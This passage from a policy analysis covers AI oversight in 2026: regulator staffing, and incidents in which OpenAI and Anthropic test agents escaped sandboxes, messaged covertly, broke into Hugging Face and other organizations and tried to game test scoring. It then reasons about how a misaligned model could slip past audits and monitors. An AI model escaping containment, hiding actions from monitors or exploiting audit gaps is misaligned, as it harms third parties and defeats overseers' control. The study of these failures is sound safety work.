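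This is stronger evidence about the effect of a visit than the shutdown study, but it cannot show what happens when visits stop altogether. Managers at the 409 uninspected workplaces still knew that an inspector might come. If the agency had closed, both groups might have become more dangerous, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The study also counted ordinary injuries, and at Texas City these fell while the danger of an explosion remained.

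Neither study involved an industry like AI, and the difference could matter. Factory and smokestack inspectors know what a working machine guard or filter looks like. Experts agree much less about how to recognize a safe AI model, so an AI regulator depends more on the skill of its staff.

### Who watches frontier AI in late 2026

The US Commerce Department has a unit that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its work grew out of voluntary agreements in which leading developers promised to share details of their models. Without a developer's cooperation, it can test a released model much as a customer could, but it cannot examine models still in development.

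CAISI has $10 million a year and has lost staff (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

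CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the move will bring the center more money and influence. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening while the center publishes nothing.

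Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. The Associated Press put its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. According to an undated opinion article in the European Business Review, it had more than 150 staff and no law to enforce. Developers that want its expertise can give it access to unreleased models, but others can refuse. The institute is therefore probably better at recognizing faults than at getting the access it needs to find them.

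The European Union's AI Office has the reverse problem. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These channels can bring in information that a developer would not volunteer.

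Counts of the AI Office's staff depend on who is included. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

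The Office has also struggled to fill senior posts. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, in 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. It has since appointed an adviser. Its workload is also growing, because recent amendments to the AI Act give it sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as a European Parliament summary explains.

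The fourth body, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), protects the networks of civilian federal agencies, which it can order to fix weaknesses, and warns water companies, power companies and others about attacks. It could therefore notice an AI model that broke into a utility, but it does not regulate AI developers and cannot see what the model did inside the developer's systems beforehand.

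CISA lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the early months of President Trump's second term. Virtually all its senior officials left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the employee behind an important program that warned organizations about ransomware also left. Members of Congress who asked for an official investigation in August said that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge. In January 2025, the administration also scrapped the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks, according to Mother Jones. CISA's staff can still respond to attacks without the board, but the government has one fewer way to learn from them.

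### Rules that bind now and promises for later

The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies agreed on dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table lists the accord separately from legal duties.

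| Measure | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | Binding | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Accord: an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety | Voluntary | By December 31, 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls, and a review by a board committee | Voluntary | By January 31, 2027 |
| Illinois audits of AI developers | Binding | From 2028 |

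Voluntary measures can still work, since an external auditor with full access could find more than a regulator that sends questionnaires. But under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept their promises. A company short of money or time could fall behind on its promises without breaking any law.

The EU's binding rules have gaps too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it covers tests under real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official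 argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The dispute matters because a dangerous model might first cause trouble during its developer's own tests. If the skeptics are right, the regulator with the strongest powers has no authority at that stage.

### Regulators that see what developers report

The Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts of the incidents insufficient, so it asked for more in October and sent further questions in November. Virkkunen said that developers were reporting incidents, as required, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

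Her last remark describes a problem that stricter reporting rules cannot solve. Suppose a developer's own checks miss one dangerous fault in five. If a regulator also examines the models and misses half of the remaining faults, one in ten gets past both. If the regulator instead relies on the developer's reports, it catches none of the faults the developer missed, and one in five still gets through. Reports do help when a company knows about a fault and is slow to fix it, because the regulator can press for a repair.

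Even one in ten is optimistic, because a regulator that uses the same kinds of test as the developer probably misses some of the same problems.

AI regulators have nothing as simple as the smokestack sensors. The closest equivalent might be an automatic feed from a developer's monitoring systems to the regulator, which would keep running if the regulator lost staff. None of the four bodies appears to have one. A feed would show only what the developer's monitors record, and companies would worry about leaks of customers' data and trade secrets. Outside inspectors who can look at raw records and choose their own tests would depend less on the developer's judgment, but they are expensive and hard to find.

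### One shock, two weaker defenses

A regulator protects the public best if it stays strong when the companies it oversees are in trouble. In AI, several links between regulators and companies make that unlikely, and each could weaken both at once (a common-cause failure).

Cutting a regulator's staff can also weaken defenses inside the companies it regulates. The power plants seem to have relaxed their own controls when the inspectors went home. An AI developer under pressure to release a model may likewise spend less on checks that nobody outside will ask about. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because the managers of a stretched company will naturally deal first with the people demanding answers.

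Developers and regulators also recruit from the same small group of specialists. The AI Office's safety unit hired one of its early members from Google and another from the British institute. After a mass departure, a developer might offer high salaries to refill its safety teams and draw people away from the regulators. A funding crash could have the opposite effect, since laid-off researchers might welcome government jobs if the government was still hiring.

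After a major incident, the developer's staff have to repair their safeguards while answering regulators' questions, and the regulator's staff have to investigate while continuing their routine work. If the investigators were already busy most of the time, even a modest rise in cases can cause long delays or lead them to read the developer's answers less carefully.

CISA is already in something like this position. On November 30, 2026, it warned that attackers were using AI tools to strike faster and at more targets, and said it had responded to many such incidents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA's staff cuts were unrelated to AI, but demand for its work rose before it had replaced the people it lost.

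### When an incident makes a regulator stronger

An incident can also bring a regulator new money and powers, because it makes the danger visible to voters and politicians. On November 25 the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people to essential roles and expected to hire over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Members of both parties in Congress formed an AI safety group that plans to respond quickly to incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to require wider incident reporting, and audits where AI systems help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Developers may ask for stronger oversight too, as OpenAI did when it urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

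The incidents did not cause all of this. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, so its enforcement powers would have started in August whatever happened in July. In June, before the summer's disclosures, the House science committee approved a bill to establish the US center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CISA's hiring partly repairs damage that the same administration did. Even if all the expected recruits arrive and nobody else leaves, the agency will still have roughly 400 to 600 fewer people than in January 2025.

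The new strength may also be temporary. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 CISA posts and cut $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Nominee Michael LoSapio told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security. He has a point, since an agency that hires quickly can end up with many inexperienced staff, but losing a third of a workforce is hard to make up for with better spending.

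Recovery also takes longer than most shocks. The homeland security secretary said in June that hiring the 600 or so people CISA needed could take a year, and in September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance. New staff have to learn the work from experienced colleagues, who have less time for their own cases while they teach. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, about half a year after the incidents. Even if a shock eventually leaves regulators stronger, they can be at their weakest in the months when developers are also repairing their defenses.

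## AI developers under strain in 2026

A regulator that relies on a developer's reports cannot learn of a fault before the developer does, and in 2026 developers were slow to find out what their models were doing. On July 11, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later, but OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that the intruders were probably its own agents.

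The breach was a different kind of shock from those most accident studies describe. The strain on OpenAI and its rival Anthropic came mainly from rising demands, and neither had been through cuts like those at Bhopal or on the Greek railways. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes both companies racing toward stock market listings while their models improved much faster than expected. Each company had to work out what its agents had already done and build its next model at the same time.

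### Four predictions

The history of accidents gives reason to expect four things of an organization in this position:

- Investigators will find weaknesses that are older than the accident, as Turner and Reason would expect.
- The organization will be slow to detect the trouble, because dormant failures stay hidden until somebody tests for them.
- Safety staff will fall behind, because an investigation gives more work to people who were already busy.
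- The organization will keep operating while it rebuilds its safeguards, as the Zurich control center kept handling flights during its technical work.

Anyone who draws up this list today already knows roughly what happened in 2026, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Finding latent conditions also proves little unless somebody had noticed them before the accident, because Reason expected almost any investigation to turn them up. The prediction about continued operation could fail more easily, because a company can always stop.

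### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit security flaws. The agents work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of how that separation failed.

The first known sign came on April 20, when agents wrote a file to a software service that many runs shared. On May 12, an agent used the service to ask for a file it was missing, and other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but both continued through June.

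On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run overloaded the service, which crashed late on July 4. Responders discovered only then that the agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again within about a day.

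Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Dubach counts 17,613 separate actions by adding the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

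On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems finally led to the truth. While following it up, OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

Several safeguards that protect OpenAI's commercial products were missing from these tests:

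| Safeguard | State during the tests | What OpenAI concluded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking activity | Off, so that the tests would measure full ability | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |
| The standard instructions and set-up of OpenAI's coding product | Replaced by lighter, generic instructions | They can cut attempts to break into outside systems to under 1% of the earlier rate |
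| A second model that reviews risky actions | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was given |
| Automated reading of the agents' written reasoning | Used mainly for coding work inside the company | The expanded version would have alerted security staff over a day before the breach |
| Separation from the internet | In place, but broken by May 26 and again on July 8 | OpenAI has since rebuilt it |
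| Alarms for suspicious activity | Working on June 27, July 5 and July 19 | Staff did not see the full significance until July 20 |

OpenAI had a sensible reason to switch off the filters, because otherwise it would have measured the filters and not the model. But the decision to test the model at full strength removed several protections at once, making it a deliberate common-cause failure. Safety then depended on the sandbox, the alarms and the people who responded to them.

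The "would have" findings deserve some caution. OpenAI ran these checks after the event, on behavior it already knew about, and calls some of them preliminary. A monitor that detects a past incident may do worse on new ones.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a partial outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

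OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's findings, although METR says any important removal is noted. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the account of the missed alerts rests on OpenAI's word. The admissions are believable because companies rarely invent mistakes that make them look bad, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the list is complete.

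### Warnings that people had already seen

Many of the weaknesses predated the breach. Some ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, as the benchmark's developers had said. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot succeed honestly and has been trained not to give up will try other things. OpenAI found that the agents it allowed to work longest were more likely to end up on the board.

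Errors in training had made this worse. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to re-create a program copied the original, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training, as had attempts to probe systems outside the task. The model that did most of the damage was also trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI closed that gap on July 5, almost eight weeks after the first message.

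A latent condition can also be in third-party software. While testing its defenses in the autumn, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was dangerous, and they released no new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Users of the released version therefore went without the fix for about eight months.

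People at OpenAI noticed the weaknesses in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, early enough to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the technical report as showing that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This was partly because information did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had recognized the message board by June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it in early July. Similarly, at Bhopal, someone knew about each gap, but nobody put them together.

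Hindsight could make these warnings look clearer than they were. Responders may deal with many alerts that come to nothing, and without knowing how many, outsiders cannot judge how unusual it was to let a run continue. This concern applies less to the June 27 decision than to the others, because the responders had found out that agents were communicating in secret and probing the network. They then decided that this was acceptable in a hacking test.

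OpenAI has since changed the rule. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. As with an airline's minimum equipment list, the decision is made in advance. The run of June 27 would have stopped two weeks before the breach under this rule, because the alert was genuine.

California's attorney general takes a harsher view of the same events. According to andreyex.ru's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*, a Russian-language account, the state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company lost control of agents during testing in at least 80 episodes, ignored signs that agents were getting out, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says it investigated the Hugging Face breach, strengthened its protections and is working to detect unwanted behavior.

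Finding old weaknesses at a company that had an accident doesn't show that they are rarer elsewhere, and they probably aren't. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, most of which led to no known disaster. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the results. Logs that include harmless incidents would provide the comparison cases that accident reports lack.

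### How long it took to find out

Anthropic, like OpenAI, discovered its agents' behavior late. It paid a testing company, Irregular, to help evaluate its models, and the two accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times. Agents then attacked outside companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the faulty tests back to April. Anthropic's researchers had at first taken the Hugging Face breach as evidence that their approach was safer.

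The table lists the main incidents with available dates. The third column shows when someone linked the activity to the developer's agents, which can be much later than when the victim noticed an intruder.

| Incident | Began | Traced to the agents | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection | April | By late July | Late July |
| Secret messages and internet access in OpenAI's research environment | May | Around May 26, by one team | August |
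| Attack on a popular software service, which outside researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents | May | September | September |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Internet access by a model in training at OpenAI | September | By about September 20 | Late September |
| Agent at OpenAI writes scripts to copy outgoing email in secret, but doesn't run them | A few weeks before November 18 | By November 18 | November 18 |

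Anthropic's case took about three months to come to light, and the attack on the software service took about four. Both fit the prediction of late detection well, though their causes differ. Anthropic's open connection was a dormant failure in the ordinary sense, since nobody had checked whether the connection was blocked. At OpenAI the alarms worked, but people failed to recognize what they meant.

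Detection may have improved in the autumn, as the table suggests, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and was looking much harder. But the table was drawn up at the end of November, so it can include a September incident only if somebody found it within about two months. Any that take four months to find are still missing. Whether detection got faster can't be judged fairly until well into 2027.

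Some cases are too poorly documented for the table. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) says that Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read nonpublic files and wrote others to an internal government server. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in ways it had not expected, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI does not consider any of these actions breaches.

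In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and dates them to July and August. Those are more likely the months when the companies disclosed the cases, since Anthropic's faulty tests began in April. Cross also cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If about one run in 12 goes wrong in a government institute's own tests, carelessness at one company does not fully explain the problem.

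Minutes matter more after an alert at an AI developer than they would in a refinery with a slow leak. On July 19 the decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and gave themselves a new administrator account. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious trouble and to give them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

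### Tens of thousands of cases

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which models got around monitors or other restrictions. Most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm, according to the summary in *Mother Jones*.

The figure is hard to compare with the 80 episodes in California's complaint or the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI had notified by late October, because an incident could be anything from a model ignoring one restriction in a test to a model breaking into another company. Even minor cases take time to review. At two hours each, 20,000 cases would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. At ten minutes each, they would take fewer than two people. How far investigators fall behind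 therefore depends mostly on how quickly they can sort the harmless cases from the rest.

Developers can use AI to do the sorting. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to read and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs in a similar way. This clears the queue quickly but misses some things, as an engineer does when skimming alerts to keep up.

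Nobody has published how long cases wait, how many remain open or how many staff work on them. The volume of work is consistent with the predicted backlog, as is OpenAI still informing organizations three months after the breach, but without those figures the prediction is only partly tested.

The number of people working on safety is also in dispute. In March 2026, before any of these disclosures, a Bloomberg column republished by Mint estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%). After the companies declined to give figures, the research firm Glass.ai had counted them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai defined safety work broadly and included temporary fellows, but it probably still missed some people.

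OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own. Anthropic argued that its safety work runs through all its main teams, so the count of 119 specialists "materially understates" the true number. This is a fair point about how the company works, but outsiders cannot check it. People under deadline pressure also find it easiest to postpone work that everyone is responsible for.

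More staff might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's responders were on duty on June 27, investigated the alert and understood much of it, but they had no rule for when to stop a test and no clear idea of whom to tell. The staff shortage may matter more now that they have to investigate past activity as well as monitor current activity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources toward safety in August. Staff who transfer from other work will need time to learn the job, as CISA's recruits do.

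### What stopped and what kept running

Until mid-July, OpenAI behaved much as the safety literature predicts. It let the tests continue after the June 27 alert, and it restarted them one day after rebuilding a service that agents had taken over. It had fixed the faults it knew about but did not know why the agents had taken over the service. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days after the restart.

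After July 20 the prediction does worse, because OpenAI repeatedly cut its activity:

- On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.
- In August it paused part of its frontier training, according to Heath.
- In September it paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access.
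- It also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These steps slowed OpenAI while it was competing with well-funded rivals. They also contradict the complaint in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that AI companies call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. Shelving the model is probably the strongest counterexample, because OpenAI could have sold it.

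By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the suspect family of models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. An emergency stop is a typical place for a dormant failure because people rarely use it and may not test it under realistic conditions.

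OpenAI's customers saw little of this. The company says that the July breach did not affect the availability of its products, and on September 3 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers, according to Agence France-Presse's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was eight days after it published the list of safeguards it still had to build. OpenAI could argue that customers were never exposed to the same danger because its products carry filters and reviews that the July tests lacked. The comparison with the FAA's flight cuts is therefore imperfect. OpenAI cut the research that had caused the trouble and kept the paying service running, which may have been the right priority.

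It is harder to say whether the pauses lasted long enough. OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of its own agents attack its defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledges in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says it repaired what they found, and that they discovered no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

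According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the new arrangement keeps training and testing in an offline environment with several layers of isolation. Training resumed on October 1, but the company didn't announce this until October 23, so nobody outside had a chance to object before the restart.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed everything that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors who find a fault normally check that it has been repaired. Until someone does this at OpenAI, the evidence that the pause achieved its purpose comes from OpenAI,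 which wanted to end the pause.

### The dispute over safety culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned in the autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI reacts to problems only after they appear, which guarantees failures. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The newsletter thezvi quotes him at length, along with several replies.

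Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He thought that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", defended the company's policy of iterative deployment, releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong. He argued that if the industry has now learned that further scaling is too dangerous, it learned this thanks to that policy. Miles Brundage, who had helped spread the idea, replied that iterative deployment had given companies a license to be sloppy and to ship products with known flaws.

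Learning by trial and error works only if small mistakes come before large ones and somebody learns from them. At OpenAI the small mistakes did come first, with a stray file in April, a note asking for help in May and an alert in June. OpenAI had about twelve weeks of early signs but drew the lesson only after another company had suffered the consequences. This counts more against how OpenAI practiced trial and error than against the approach itself. Still, a company that depends on learning from mistakes needs staff with the time and authority to act on minor ones, and the race to release models makes that harder.

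In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) support Robinson's main point from the perspective of safety research. They argue that the technology industry widely shares the conditions that preceded Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of Challenger, including constant rush, weak internal controls, neglected maintenance and cultures that discourage bad news. In their view, the AI industry focuses on better components and benchmarks, although safety depends on the whole organization. They also think AI is less novel than its developers believe, and they reject talk of existential risk, which they say distracts from the ordinary causes of accidents.

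The Hugging Face breach fits most of this account. An alert was not escalated and a restart came too soon, and both failures are familiar from refineries. But unlike the gas that leaked at Bhopal, hundreds of agents at OpenAI did something like searching for gaps in the defenses and telling one another where to find them. A failure rate calculated from past faults is little help in predicting how long a gap will last when something is looking for it. Engineers from older industries could teach AI companies a great deal about escalation and maintenance, but they have less experience with a hazard that adapts to the defenses around it.

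Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for systems much more capable than today's. He rates Anthropic's safety culture well above OpenAI's but sees complacency at Anthropic too, among staff who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things. Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February, warning of pressure "to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September over fears that the company and its competitors were building tools that could destroy humanity.

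Resignations are an uncertain guide to a company's culture, because satisfied employees don't announce that they are staying. But resignations remove knowledge and critics when the company needs both, and dismissals can do more damage. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says managers told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

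OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' reply that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other organizations. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not said what information was involved. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, and outside evaluators see many of them.

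The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly or work with outsiders. In Zurich, some controllers distrusted the incident reporting scheme for a similar reason, and British Airways received far more reports after it promised not to punish the people who filed them. Evaluators with a contractual right of access would depend less on the courage of individual employees, and OpenAI said on October 9 that it was close to signing such contracts.

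## How an undetected misaligned model could pass through weakened defenses

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left notes for one another, crashed a shared service and set off alarms, and OpenAI still took weeks to understand what they were doing. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever anybody checked it would leave far fewer traces. Nobody has shown that such a model exists, but researchers have begun to measure what the defenses around AI find and miss. We can use their measurements to reason about how far such a model might get, and how much further it might get at a company that had just been through a shock.

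Suppose a company trains a model to write software and run its computer systems. The training rewards finished work, and it also accidentally gives the model the aim of keeping as much access to those systems as possible. This aim usually doesn't affect what the model does, because a model that works well keeps its access anyway. Then a third of the company's safety staff leave, but the release date doesn't change.

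### Training

The company can still correct the model's aim while it is forming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking warning signs throughout training and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. But training corrects only what shows up in graded work, and here the intended and unintended aims produce the same finished software, so they receive the same reward.

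Staff losses make such accidents more likely because people have to check each training exercise for loopholes, like the one that rewarded an OpenAI agent for copying a program it was supposed to re-create. A hurried team may also penalize bad behavior without looking for its cause, which could teach the model to stop the behavior without changing the aim behind it. Nobody knows how often training fails this way, because counting the failures would require developers to know about the aims they had missed.

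### Testing before release

Before release, auditors put the model in situations that would tempt a misaligned one, such as a chance to switch off a safety check. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's version of this audit. They trained three copies of the company's model Claude to sabotage its work and mixed them with two harmless copies. The format came from a 2025 experiment in which research teams searched a model for a hidden objective its trainers had planted.

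An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with five models, three of which were saboteurs. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The auditor's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had mostly scored those conversations correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

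The test was easy in one respect, because these saboteurs made no attempt to hide. It was also unusually hard, because the harmless copies misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone against a better-behaved comparison. The sample was also tiny, with five models and one researcher. Still, the result suggests that after a company loses its specialist, its audit may still run and produce a report on time but miss two saboteurs out of three.

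*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had more sobering results. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained each model not to admit its behavior. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any one was correct. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success varied widely by behavior. With conversation alone, the investigator found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

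The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the models it investigated were much weaker than today's best, and a planted habit may be easier to find than an aim that a model acquired by accident and rarely acts on.

Testers with one week instead of four will probably keep the quick automated tests and drop the slow reading of individual conversations. In Anthropic's experiment, that reading caught two of the saboteurs.

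### Monitoring in use

Once the company starts using the model, automated checks scan its actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and people investigate the alerts. Monitoring has an advantage over testing because the model is doing real work, so its unintended aim may finally affect its behavior. In the example, that might happen when an administrator asks the model to reduce its own permissions.

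Such moments may be rare. If the model misbehaves in one session out of every 100,000, the chance that a sample of *n* sessions contains at least one case is:

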